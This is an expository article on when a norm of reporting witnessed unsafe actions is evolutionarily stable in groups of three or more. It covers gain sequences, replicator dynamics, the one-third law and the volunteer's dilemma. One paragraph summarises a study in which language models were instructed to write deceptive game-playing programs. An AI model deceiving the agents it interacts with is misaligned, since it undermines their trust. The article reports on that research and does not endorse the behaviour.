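# When norms such as mutual reporting are evolutionarily stable in groups of three or more

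## How a norm spreads or dies out in groups

A norm is a rule of behaviour that most members of a population follow, such as reporting an unsafe action that one has witnessed. Like many norms, this one burdens the follower while much of the benefit goes to others, so it may not last once a few members stop following it. Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematics used to study whether such a norm can last. Biologists developed it from the 1960s onwards to explain animal behaviour, and economists and computer scientists later adopted it. It differs from classical game theory mainly in not assuming that players are rational. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) instead describes individuals who carry fixed strategies, meet and receive payoffs. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, while the others become rarer.

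The theory's best-known concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, it earns more than any rare alternative. Maynard Smith and Price were thinking of contests between two animals. Reporting usually involves more than two individuals, because the effect of one report tends to depend on how many other group members also report. Biologists were slow to study games with three or more players, which *Multi-Player Matrix Games* (Broom, Cannings and Vickers, 1997) attributes to the complexity of such games.

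### Three witnesses

Suppose several agents share a task and one of them does something unsafe. The N others see it, and each can report it at a cost c or stay silent at no cost. N excludes the offender, who has no decision to make in this game. Every witness gets the same benefit from any reports, whether or not they reported. In the simplest version, each witness gets a benefit b if at least a fixed number of them report, and no benefit otherwise. The benefit can also grow with each report.

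Suppose there are three witnesses, and each one who reports loses 9 points. One report on its own is easy to dismiss and gives each witness only 4 points. A second report backs up the first and adds 8 points, and a third adds 16. If a witness's two colleagues stay silent, she gets 4 − 9 = −5 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. If one colleague reports, she gets 12 − 9 = 3 by reporting and 4 by staying silent. If both report, she gets 28 − 9 = 19 by reporting and 12 by staying silent.

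Subtracting the payoff for silence from the payoff for reporting in each case gives −5, −1 and 7. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) call such a list the gain sequence in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*. Its entries are d_0, d_1, …, d_(N−1), where d_k is what a witness gains by reporting rather than staying silent when k of the other N − 1 witnesses report.

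N numbers are enough only because the game is symmetric. All witnesses have the same two options, and each witness's payoff depends only on their own choice and how many others report, not on which others report. If one colleague's report carried more weight than another's, the number of reporters would not be enough to determine the payoffs.

Groups form at random from a much larger population. A share x of the population follows the norm and reports, and the rest stay silent. The population is well mixed, meaning that each agent is equally likely to be grouped with any other. When a few silent agents appear among reporters, or a few reporters among silent agents, they invade if their share grows.

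### The replicator equation

In a randomly formed group each colleague is a reporter with probability x. With three witnesses, the chance that neither colleague reports is (1 − x)², the chance that exactly one does is 2x(1 − x), and the chance that both do is x². Multiplying each gain by its chance and adding up gives the average gain from following the norm:

g(x) = (1 − x)² d_0 + 2x(1 − x) d_1 + x² d_2

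The recipe is the same for any group size. The chance that exactly k of N − 1 colleagues report is the binomial probability C(N−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k), where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k colleagues out of N − 1. The gain function is therefore

g(x) = sum over k from 0 to N − 1 of C(N−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k) d_k

For the three witnesses above, the average gain from reporting rather than staying silent is g(x) = 4x² + 8x − 5, where x is the share of the population that reports. The gain is −3.24 when a fifth of the population reports and +3.96 when four fifths do. It is zero at x = 0.5, so reporters do better than silent agents only when more than half the population reports.

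To get from an average gain to a change in the population one needs a rule for how strategies spread. The usual rule goes back to Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, who described the changing mix of strategies with differential equations. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the average of the whole population. With two strategies the population average is x times the reporters' payoff plus (1 − x) times the silent agents' payoff, and a line of algebra shows that reporters exceed it by (1 − x)g(x). Multiplying by their present share x gives the replicator equation:

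dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x)

The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so it affects only how fast the population changes, and the sign of g(x) determines the direction. The population stops changing at its rest points, which are x = 0, where everyone is silent, x = 1, where everyone reports, and any share in between where g(x) = 0. A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. An interior rest point is stable when g(x) is positive just below it and negative just above it, because reporting then spreads when the share of reporters is slightly below the rest point and declines when it is slightly above.

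In the example, the rest point at x = 0.5 is unstable because reporting earns less than silence below it and more above it. A population that starts with 45 per cent reporters ends in universal silence, and one that starts with 55 per cent ends in universal reporting. The result doesn't depend on which outcome is better for the agents. Both are stable, even though each witness earns 19 when all report and 0 when none do.

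### Evolutionary stability with N players

The replicator equation describes how a population changes over time. The ESS concept is narrower and concerns whether a small group of deviants can do better in a population that is already in some state. *Evolutionary stable strategies and game dynamics for n-person games* (Palm, 1984) extended the concept from two players to any number, and Broom and colleagues put it in the form that most later work uses.

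Let nearly everyone play a resident strategy and let a small fraction ε play a mutant strategy. All the other members of a player's group come from this mixed population. The resident strategy is evolutionarily stable against the mutant if it earns strictly more for every sufficiently small ε:

u(resident; N − 1 random co-players) > u(mutant; N − 1 random co-players)

Here u is the average payoff of the strategy before the semicolon. A strategy is an ESS if it passes this test against every mutant, including mixed strategies, under which an agent reports on some occasions and not on others. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Blanc and Hansen, 2022) uses the term invasion barrier for the largest fraction of a given mutant that the resident strategy can withstand. In the three-witness example, universal reporting has an invasion barrier of one half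 against agents who always stay silent, which is the distance from x = 1 to the unstable rest point.

Mutants are rare, so a player's N − 1 co-players are usually all residents. The first step is therefore to compare what the resident and mutant strategies earn among resident co-players. If they earn the same, the next step is to compare their payoffs with exactly one mutant co-player, then with two, and so on up to N − 1. Broom and colleagues proved that the resident strategy is stable against the mutant exactly when it earns more in the first unequal comparison. If every comparison is equal, the resident strategy is not an ESS. Mutants then have no disadvantage, and Broom and Rychtář (2016) point out in *Nonlinear and multiplayer evolutionary games* that the mutants' share can rise or fall by chance, a process known as drift.

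If a report lowers the reporter's payoff by 16 instead of 9, the gain sequence becomes −12, −8, 0. In a population of reporters, an agent with two reporting colleagues then earns 12 whether it stays silent or reports (28 − 16 = 12). The occasional group with one silent colleague breaks the tie. In that group a reporter gets 12 − 16 = −4 and a silent agent gets 4, so silence invades.

An exact tie like this is a coincidence of the payoffs, and a slightly lower cost would remove it. But in a mixed population at an interior rest point, a tie is unavoidable, because reporting and silence must earn the same on average or their shares would still be changing. Every mutant therefore ties with the residents in the first comparison, and stability normally depends on the second. For two strategies, Broom and colleagues reduce the second comparison to the condition that the gain from reporting must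 fall as reporting becomes more common.

That is also the condition for a stable rest point of the replicator equation. In *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, Bukowski and Miękisz (2004) proved that in symmetric games with two strategies, the ESSs and the stable rest points are the same, whatever the number of players. This is because with two strategies, a mutant can differ from the residents only by reporting more or less often. A mutant that reports more often pushes the population's share of reports slightly up, and it loses out exactly when g is negative there. One that reports less often pushes the share slightly down, and it loses out exactly when g is positive there. These are the two signs that make a rest point stable. A stable share of one half can therefore mean either that half the agents always report or that every agent reports half the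 time.

With three or more strategies, an ESS is still a stable rest point, a result Bukowski and Miękisz credit to Palm, but some stable rest points are not ESSs, even in two-player games. Blanc and Hansen note that in a two-player game every ESS has a single invasion barrier that holds against all mutants. This can fail in larger groups. In *Static Stability in Games*, Milchtaich (2017) constructed a four-player game with three strategies in which an ESS has a barrier against each mutant separately but no single barrier above zero that covers them all. So there may be no definite number of deviants below which invasion always fails. This problem does not arise when agents choose only between reporting and silence, but it may when some agents also punish or report only under certain conditions.

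### Reading the outcome from the signs

The gain function is a polynomial of degree at most N − 1. In groups larger than five, the degree can be five or higher, and no general formula gives the roots of such polynomials. For years researchers analysed these games one at a time, with long algebra or by computer. Peña and colleagues showed that much of this work is unnecessary, because most of the answer can be read from the signs of the gain sequence.

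Their rule has a part for each end of the range and a part for the middle. Leave out any zeros in the gain sequence. Then:

- Universal silence (x = 0) is stable if and only if the first remaining gain is negative.
- Universal reporting (x = 1) is stable if and only if the last remaining gain is positive.
- The number of interior rest points equals the number of sign changes in the sequence, or is lower by an even number. In symbols, R(g) = S(d) − 2i, where R(g) counts the roots of g between 0 and 1 (a double root counts twice), S(d) counts the sign changes and i is 0, 1, 2 or more.

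The conditions at the two ends restate the tie-break. When hardly anyone reports, a reporter nearly always has no colleagues who report, so d_0 determines whether reporting spreads. If d_0 is zero, d_1 determines it, and so on. When nearly everyone reports, d_(N−1) determines whether reporting persists. If d_(N−1) is zero, d_(N−2) determines it, and so on down.

Descartes' rule of signs limits the number of interior rest points. Duong, Tran and Han (2018) show how to apply it in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games*. Dividing g(x) by (1 − x)^(N−1) and writing y for x/(1 − x), the ratio of reporters to silent agents, gives a polynomial in y. Its coefficients are the gains d_k, each multiplied by a positive binomial coefficient, so they have the same signs as the gains. The number of positive roots, and so of interior rest points, either equals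 the number of sign changes in the gain sequence or is smaller by an even number.

If the sequence has at most one sign change, there is nothing to subtract, so the signs alone determine how the norm spreads or dies out. There are four possible patterns. The table shows one example of each, all with three witnesses and a cost of 9, differing only in how much each successive report is worth.

| Worth of first, second and third report to each witness | Gain sequence | Signs | Where the population ends up |
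|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | −5, −5, −5 | all negative | universal silence |
| 16, 16, 16 | 7, 7, 7 | all positive | universal reporting |
| 4, 8, 16 | −5, −1, 7 | minus, then plus | silence from below x = 0.5, reporting from above it |
| 16, 8, 4 | 7, −1, −5 | plus, then minus | half report, half stay silent |

If the gain from reporting is negative however many others report, the norm cannot last at any level of support. Even a population of 99 per cent reporters drifts steadily towards silence, although this leaves the agents worse off. In the example, they go from 12 − 9 = 3 points each to zero. This is the standard public goods problem, because a report gives three witnesses 4 points each, 12 in all, which is more than the 9 points the reporter gives up, but the reporter gets only 4 of them back.

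The opposite case, in which all gains are positive, is uninteresting for enforcement. Each member does better by reporting, whatever the others do, so a few reporters are enough to make reporting spread through a silent population until everyone reports.

A sequence that goes from minus to plus describes a norm that holds once established but cannot start from nothing. Universal silence and universal reporting are both ESSs, and which one a population reaches depends on its history. The norm's security depends on the position of the unstable rest point. At a cost of 9, the three witnesses' norm survives until half the population has gone silent. At a cost of 12, the rest point is about 0.73, so a shock that silences 27 per cent of the population is enough to end the norm. At a cost of 16, the norm has no protection left.

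When the signs go from plus to minus, reporting persists but does not become universal. A rare reporter does well because its report adds a lot. Once reporters are common, another report adds too little to make up for the points the reporter loses by making it, and silent agents still benefit from others' reports. At the stable mixture in the table, everyone earns 14 points on average, compared with the 19 they would earn if all reported. Strictly speaking, the mixture of reporting and silence is evolutionarily stable here, while the norm "report unsafe actions that you witness" is not.

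The first and last entries of the sequence are often enough to identify the pattern, because gains that steadily rise or steadily fall with the number of other reporters can change sign only once. For a constant cost, Peña and colleagues relate the pattern to the shape of the benefit. When the cost lies between the worth of the first report and that of the final one, the pattern is minus then plus if each further report is worth more than the last, and plus then minus if each is worth less.

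Two-player games have only two gains, so they always follow one of these four patterns. In larger groups, the gains can change sign more than once, and even three agents can have two interior rest points.

### What the model takes for granted

The binomial weights in g(x) apply when groups form at random. If reporters tend to be grouped with other reporters, the weights change, and the same gains can lead to a different outcome.

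A second assumption is that payoffs drive changes in how common each strategy is. Peña and colleagues leave open whether strategies pass on through genes or through individual or social learning, so long as the shares follow the replicator equation. Gokhale and Traulsen mention one process that leads to dynamics of this type in a very large population, in which individuals compare payoffs in pairs and imitate. The model therefore excludes agents that report because a designer fixed their behaviour, if nobody revises that behaviour in light of the results. It also excludes agents that look ahead. Three far-sighted witnesses might agree to move together from silence, which yields 0 points, to reporting, which yields 19. Copying cannot bring about that move, because a lone reporter loses 5 points and others have no reason to imitate it. Copying also cannot revive a strategy that no one plays,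 so at x = 0 some error or experiment has to supply the first reporter.

The equation also treats the population as infinitely large, which removes chance. In a finite population luck can carry a strategy to complete takeover even when payoffs are against it. Gokhale and Traulsen report that in small populations being an ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability, and that in large finite ones it is necessary but not sufficient. The natural benchmark is a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage at all, whose chance of eventually taking over is one divided by the size of the population. When payoffs have only a weak influence on who gets copied and the population is large, a single reporter among silent agents beats that benchmark if

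N d_0 + (N − 1) d_1 + … + 1 · d_(N−1) > 0

For gains of −5, −1 and 7, the weighted sum is −15 − 2 + 7 = −10, so a lone reporter has a worse than neutral chance of overturning universal silence. If the first report is instead worth 8 points, while the second still adds 8 and the third 16, the gains become −1, −1 and 7, and the sum is −3 − 2 + 7 = +2. The lone reporter's chance is then better than neutral, even though universal silence is an ESS in both cases.

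## Three agents: what pairwise analysis misses

Most results in evolutionary game theory concern two players. Researchers often extend them to larger groups by assuming that each member plays a separate two-player game with every other member and adds up the payoffs. *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale, 2013) opens with the biologist William Hamilton's objection that human life is not just "a disjoined collection of two person games". Pairwise analysis is still exact for some group games, which can be identified from the gain sequence alone.

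### When a group is a sum of pairs

Suppose each witness plays the same two-player game with each of the N − 1 others. Reporting instead of staying silent gains her e_0 against a silent colleague and e_1 against a reporting one. If k colleagues report, her total gain is

d_k = (N − 1 − k) e_0 + k e_1

Each colleague who switches from silence to reporting changes this total by e_1 − e_0, whatever the rest of the group does, so the gains lie on a straight line in k. Conversely, any gains on a straight line can be written as sums of pairwise gains, with e_0 = d_0/(N − 1) and e_1 = d_(N−1)/(N − 1).

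If the gains lie on a line, so does their average:

g(x) = (1 − x) d_0 + x d_(N−1)

If the gains lie on a straight line that is not zero throughout, the line crosses zero at most once. The game then has at most one interior rest point, however large the group, and a two-player table predicts its course correctly. The payoffs themselves can be nonlinear, provided the nonlinear part adds the same amount for reporters and silent agents, because such additions change neither the rest points nor their stability, as Bukowski and Miękisz note.

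For three witnesses, the test is whether d_1 lies halfway between d_0 and d_2. The earlier example, with reports worth 4, 8 and 16 points and a cost of 9, fails because its gains are −5, −1 and 7, and the halfway value would be 1. A straight line from −5 to 7 crosses zero at x = 0.42, while the true tipping point is 0.5. Pairwise analysis correctly finds a tipping point between universal silence and universal reporting, but it wrongly predicts that a population with 45 per cent reporters would move to universal reporting, when it would move to universal silence.

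### Two reports out of three

The error is worse when the gains rise and then fall. Suppose there are three witnesses, and each gets b = 3 if at least two of them report and no benefit otherwise. Reporting lowers the reporter's payoff by c = 1.

| Colleagues who report | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from silence | Gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

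A witness's report makes a difference only when exactly one colleague reports. She is then pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides whether the group gets the benefit. With no reporting colleague her report achieves nothing, and with two it is superfluous. Weighting the gains by their chances gives

g(x) = −(1 − x)² + 4x(1 − x) − x² = −1 + 6x − 6x²

which is zero at x = (3 ± √3)/6, or about 0.21 and 0.79. The average gain is −1 at both ends of the range and +0.5 in the middle. From below 0.21 the population falls to universal silence. From anywhere between the two rest points it climbs to 0.79, and from above 0.79 it sinks back to it. So 0.21 is unstable and 0.79 is stable.

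Universal reporting is not stable, but the norm survives in a weaker form that works fairly well. When 79 per cent of the population reports, about 88 per cent of groups get their two reports, and the average agent earns 1.87, compared with 2 if everyone reported and 0 if nobody did.

No two-player game with two strategies has this pair of rest points, because its gain function is a straight line. To see what pairwise analysis misses, suppose the third witness's choice is fixed. If she stays silent, the other two reports are both needed, so each of the other witnesses gains −1 from reporting when the other is silent and 2 when the other reports. Played alone, that game has an unstable rest point at one third reporting, and above that point the population moves to universal reporting, which is stable. If she reports, only one more report is needed, and the gains become 2 and −1. Played alone,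 that game leads to a stable mixture with two thirds reporting. The third witness's choice determines which game the other two play, and a two-player table leaves that choice out.

A population with 60 per cent reporters would rise to 79 per cent, but testing a single deviant in an otherwise uniform group does not reveal this. A lone reporter among silent agents loses 1 point compared with staying silent, and a silent agent among reporters saves 1 point by not reporting. Linear interpolation between these two results would give the wrong prediction that silence does better from every starting point and that reporting would collapse from 60 per cent.

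The signs of the gains don't determine the outcome either. For any benefit b and cost c, the gain function is g(x) = 2bx(1 − x) − c, which peaks at b/2 − c when half the population reports. The two interior rest points therefore exist only if b is more than twice c. Raising the cost from 1 to 1.6 changes the gains to −1.6, 1.4 and −1.6, which have the same signs as before, but the population now moves to silence from any starting point. At a cost of 1.4 the mixture still exists, but the rest points have moved to 0.37 and 0.63, so a smaller shock can push the population below the tipping point.

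### Every kind of three-agent game

Bukowski and Miękisz classified all symmetric three-player games with two strategies. They found seven categories, three of which require an exact equality among the payoffs. The other four fit in a table once their payoffs are rewritten as gains from reporting.

| d_0 (no colleague reports) | d_2 (both report) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | universal silence and universal reporting |
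| positive | negative | one mixture |
| negative | negative | universal silence, plus a mixture if d_1 is positive and larger than √(d_0 d_2) |
| positive | positive | universal reporting, plus a mixture if d_1 is negative and its size exceeds √(d_0 d_2) |

The two-out-of-three game belongs in the third row because d_1 is 2 and the square root is 1. For the last row, suppose the first report is worth 12 points because it opens a case, the second only 1 because it repeats the first, and the third 12 because a unanimous group is hard to ignore. Reporting takes 9 points from the reporter, so the net gains are 3, −8 and 3. If more than 84 per cent report at the start, reporting becomes universal. Otherwise it settles at 16 per cent.

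In both of these games, an evolutionarily stable mixture exists alongside an evolutionarily stable pure strategy. That cannot happen with two players. Bukowski and Miękisz cite an older theorem that if a two-player game has a stable mixture of all its strategies, it has no other ESS, and every population containing all the strategies ends up at that mixture. An analyst who knows only two-player games could therefore find the 79 per cent mixture, verify that it is stable, and wrongly conclude that the norm will recover from any shock.

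A game needs at least four agents to have two different stable mixtures of reporting and silence. Bukowski and Miękisz constructed a four-player game whose gains are in the proportions 9, −13, 13 and −9. The population settles with a quarter playing the first strategy if fewer than half play it at the start, and with three quarters playing it if more than half do. A population in which everyone plays the same strategy is not stable.

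Risk dominance, a familiar rule for choosing between two stable outcomes, also fails with three players. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called one equilibrium risk-dominant over another when, roughly, it is the safer choice for a player unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric two-player game with two stable pure strategies, the risk-dominant one does better against a partner equally likely to play either strategy. It also has the larger basin of attraction, which is the set of starting shares that lead to it. Bukowski and Miękisz give a three-player game, with gains of −3, −1 and 4, in which the risk-dominant strategy has the smaller basin. The first strategy is risk-dominant by the criterion Kim derived for larger groups in 1996, but it spreads only from a share above 0.535.

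### How many rest points to expect

With more agents and more strategies the possible outcomes multiply. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, showed that a game with N players and n strategies has at most

(N − 1)^(n − 1)

isolated interior rest points, meaning isolated population states in which every strategy is present and all earn the same. Equal payoffs impose n − 1 equations, each a polynomial of degree N − 1, and the number of isolated solutions cannot exceed the product of the degrees. Han, Traulsen and Gokhale (2012), in *On equilibrium properties of evolutionary multi-player games with random payoff matrices*, gave the formal proof and constructed games that reach the maximum. For two players the formula gives one, whatever the number of strategies. For four agents who can report, stay silent or punish, it gives nine.

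With two strategies, stable and unstable rest points normally alternate, so at most about half of these points are stable.

Few games have the maximum number of interior rest points. Han and colleagues asked how often a three-player, two-strategy game with random payoffs has two. The two outer gains must have the same sign and the middle gain the opposite sign, which happens in a quarter of such games. The middle gain must also be large enough, as in the table above, and it is in a little over half of that quarter. When the payoffs are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the exact probability is 61/450, or about 13.6 per cent. For a normal distribution, it is 13.4 per cent. With four players, the probability of reaching the maximum of three interior rest points is only 1.7 per cent.

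On average, larger groups have far fewer interior rest points than the maximum. In *Analysis of the expected density of internal equilibria*, Duong and Han (2015) found that, with two strategies and normally distributed gains, the expected number grows roughly with the square root of N − 1.

These figures assume random payoffs, as if nothing were known about the game. The payoffs of reporting are not random, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often reporting norms have two interior rest points. For example, a rule that requires two reports out of three produces two such points whenever the benefit exceeds twice the cost.

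### The one-third law for groups

The earlier condition for a lone reporter to beat neutral odds in a finite population generalises the two-player one-third law. The law takes a different form in larger groups.

Nowak, Sasaki, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, considered a population of constant size, here called Z. At each step one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its success, produces a copy, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. Eventually a lone reporter's line either dies out or takes over. Let a small number w measure how strongly payoffs affect success, and let g_j be the average gain from reporting when j agents in the population report. For small w, as Gokhale (2025) sets out in lecture slides, the chance of takeover is approximately

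1/Z + (w/Z²) × sum over j from 1 to Z − 1 of (Z − j) g_j

The term 1/Z is the neutral chance. The sum determines whether the reporter does better or worse than that, and it gives most weight to gains when reporters are few, because most lines that start from one agent never grow large.

In a large population, the condition for beating the neutral chance is that the integral of (1 − x)g(x) from x = 0 to x = 1 is positive. With two players, g(x) = (1 − x)d_0 + x d_1, and the integral is d_0/3 + d_1/6. This is positive exactly when 2d_0 + d_1 > 0, or equivalently when g(1/3) > 0. Therefore, if both universal silence and universal reporting are stable, selection favours a lone reporter when the tipping point is below one third, a result known as the one-third law.

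For a group of N, the same integral can be evaluated term by term. The binomial weight on d_k contributes (N − k)/(N(N + 1)), and dropping the common factor gives the earlier condition that the sum of (N − k)d_k over all k must be positive. Gokhale and Traulsen reach the same condition and also credit it to Kurokawa and Ihara's *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (2009). The gain from reporting alone counts N times as much as the gain from reporting when everyone else does.

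Gokhale and Traulsen point out that this sum has no direct connection to the position of a rest point in groups of more than two. In the two-out-of-three game, for example, the lower rest point is 0.21. This is well below one third, so by the two-player law a lone reporter should have better than neutral odds. But the weighted sum is 3(−1) + 2(2) + 1(−1) = 0, so the odds are exactly neutral. If the benefit falls from 3 to 2.9, selection works against the reporter, although the lower rest point moves only to 0.22.

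Suppose instead that nothing happens unless every member reports. The gain is then −c for every k below N − 1 and b − c when all the others report. The weights 1 to N add up to N(N + 1)/2, so the condition becomes

b/c > N(N + 1)/2

A pair needs a benefit of more than 3 times the cost, a group of three more than 6 times, and a group of ten more than 55 times. Since g(x) = bx^(N−1) − c in this game, the condition also sets a limit on the tipping point:

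x* < (2/(N(N + 1)))^(1/(N−1))

Kurokawa and Ihara present the generalised law in this form, with a limit of one third for N = 2 and 0.64 for N = 10. They were responding to the argument that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in large groups because the cooperative outcome's basin of attraction shrinks so quickly. The higher limit weakens that argument, since a lone reporter in groups of ten can beat the neutral chance even when universal reporting attracts well under half of all starting shares. The norm is still not easy to start, because the benefit to each member must grow roughly with the square of the group size.

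Lessard (2011), in *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, showed that the N-player version holds for a broad class of models of reproduction, not only the copying rule described above, provided that payoffs have a weak effect. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* adds that the conditions for cooperation can change with how weak that effect is relative to the size of the population. Even when the conditions are met, takeover can still be unlikely, because they only require its chance to exceed the neutral chance, which is one in a thousand in a population of 1,000.

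### Norms studied through two-player tables

Recent work on norms, including work on AI agents, still relies heavily on pairwise analysis. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) defines a norm as a rule for how to act on a signal together with an expectation of how the other player will act. Its main example is two drivers at a crossing with a traffic light. With two actions and two signals, there are 16 possible norms. The paper tabulates each norm's payoff against every norm, including itself, then uses the replicator equation to determine which norms spread when agents meet in random pairs.

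In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write Python programs that could read the opponent's code before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. They instructed the models to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximise their score. They ran each pairing ten times and recorded the average payoffs, and also analysed how a population containing all three types of agent would evolve. In the paired games, the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

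Two-player tables are the right tool for interactions between two parties, as at the crossing. They can also compare many strategies at once, and they give correct results for groups whose gains add up pair by pair. But when one agent in a pair misbehaves, the other is the only possible witness, so pairwise analysis can't cover cases where a witness may need a second witness's support or be able to rely on it. A norm that passes the test in pairs could have an additional tipping point in groups of three. We also can't infer from the deceptive programs' modest scores against one reader of their code how they would fare against two readers who could back each other up.

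The straight-line test assumes random grouping, but who meets whom also matters. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, found that on networks the difference between pairs and groups can determine whether cooperation arises. Star-shaped networks, in which one central agent connects to all the others, are particularly favourable to cooperation when neighbours play public goods games in groups, but otherwise fail to produce it. Wang and Su's conditions, like the one-third law, assume that payoffs have a weak effect.

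Measuring payoffs in groups takes more work than measuring them in pairs. With three types of agent, a two-player table has 9 entries, while a table for groups of three has 18, even if it makes no difference which colleague is of which type. With 16 norms, the number rises from 256 to 2,176. The extra work is small when comparing only reporting and silence. It consists of running groups of three in which an agent has zero, one or two reporting colleagues, and checking whether the gain with one lies halfway between the gains with zero and two.

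## When one report is enough

One report is often enough to stop an unsafe action. Once one witness has called the operator, a second call adds nothing, so every witness would rather leave the call to someone else. *Let George Do It* describes a hazard that nobody reports because everybody believes another person will. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this situation as a game that economists, sociologists and biologists have used since.

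### The stable mixture

One report is now enough to give each of the N witnesses the benefit b, and the cost c of reporting is smaller than b. A witness whose colleagues are all silent gains b − c by reporting. If anyone else reports, she gets b in any case, and her own report only costs her c. The gain sequence is therefore

b − c, −c, −c, …, −c

The signs go from plus to minus, the pattern that leads to a stable mixture of reporting and silence.

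A report brings the benefit only when all N − 1 colleagues are silent, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(N−1), but the reporter always pays for it. The average gain is

g(x) = b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c

and it is zero at

x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

At this share, each witness stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N stay silent is that probability raised to the power N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives the results when c is a tenth of b.

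| Witnesses (N) | Share who report (x*) | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 9.8% |

As expected, each witness reports less often in a larger group. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a larger group is also more likely to stay silent altogether. At the rest point, reporting and silence must have the same expected payoff, so the probability that a witness's colleagues are all silent must be c/b, here 10 per cent, whatever the size of the group. The whole group is silent only if she is silent too. In a pair, she is silent 10 per cent of the time, so the probability that both are silent is 1 per cent. In a group of a hundred, she is nearly always silent, so the probability that everyone is silent stays close to 10 per cent.

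Adding witnesses doesn't change what each one earns on average. A reporter gets b − c for certain, and silent agents must average the same, so everyone does as well as a lone witness who reports. With b = 10 and c = 1, ten witnesses earn a total of 90 points, but they would earn 99 if exactly one of them reported each time. Each added witness leaves a victim outside the group worse off.

### Why universal reporting needs something more

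A larger benefit raises the share of reporters but never makes reporting universal. For 99 per cent of the population to report in groups of ten, the benefit would have to be 10^18 times the cost. When everyone else reports, the harm stops with or without one more report, so the gain from adding one is −c, however large b is.

For "report unsafe actions that you witness" to be stable, an agent must therefore gain from reporting even when the others have reported. A private reward for reporting, or a penalty for silence, achieves this if it is worth more than c. A reward for silence makes reporting less attractive, and a large enough one makes the gain from reporting negative even when no one else reports. A rule that requires several reports can make more than one witness pivotal, but not when more witnesses report than the rule requires.

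Another solution is a norm that names one witness, such as the one nearest to the event. That witness loses b − c by staying silent, and each of the others loses c by reporting, so nobody gains by deviating. The symmetric game excludes this norm because its witnesses can't tell their roles apart. People who meet repeatedly can create roles by taking turns, as players with equal costs mostly did in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with pairs.

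### What people do

Psychologists had found half of this pattern before Diekmann defined the game. In 1964 newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. Later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story led John Darley and Bibb Latané to run an experiment with a staged emergency, published in 1968. As *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes the design, groups had two, three or six members, including the victim, and only one member was a real subject. An assistant faked a seizure, and the experimenters recorded whether the subject reported it. Subjects were less likely to report the seizure when there were more bystanders, which psychologists call the bystander effect.

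That agrees with the falling share x*, but it doesn't test the rising chance of silence, because only one member of each group was free to act. Testing that requires groups made up entirely of real subjects.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran such a test over 20 rounds with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each player received 1 if someone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The benefit was therefore 0.8, and c/b was 0.25. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the formula predicts. But contrary to the formula, larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer.

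Noisy choice can explain the difference. Suppose people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, and err more often when little is at stake. In the version that Goeree and colleagues used, called quantal response equilibrium, the share x of volunteers satisfies

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ g(x)

where λ measures how precisely people choose. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows they approach x*. A later reanalysis of the data, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, put λ at about 11, almost the same as the original estimate. The table compares the two predictions. The figures for noisy choice come from the fitted model and are not the raw results.

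| Group size | Share who volunteer, exact choice | Share who volunteer, noisy choice | Chance of no volunteer, exact choice | Chance of no volunteer, noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 22% | 7% |

Noise helps large groups because a needless report lowers an agent's payoff by at most c. The share of volunteers therefore can't fall below 1/(1 + e^(λc)), which is about 10 per cent here, however large the group, so a large group almost always contains a volunteer. If agents chose ten times as precisely, though, this floor would be less than one in a billion, and the original formula would hold almost exactly in groups of ordinary size.

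Some participants volunteered much more often than others, and the differences were larger than a model of identical noisy players can explain. Goeree and colleagues therefore also tried models in which people differ in how much they enjoy volunteering, or in how much they dislike volunteering when someone else has too.

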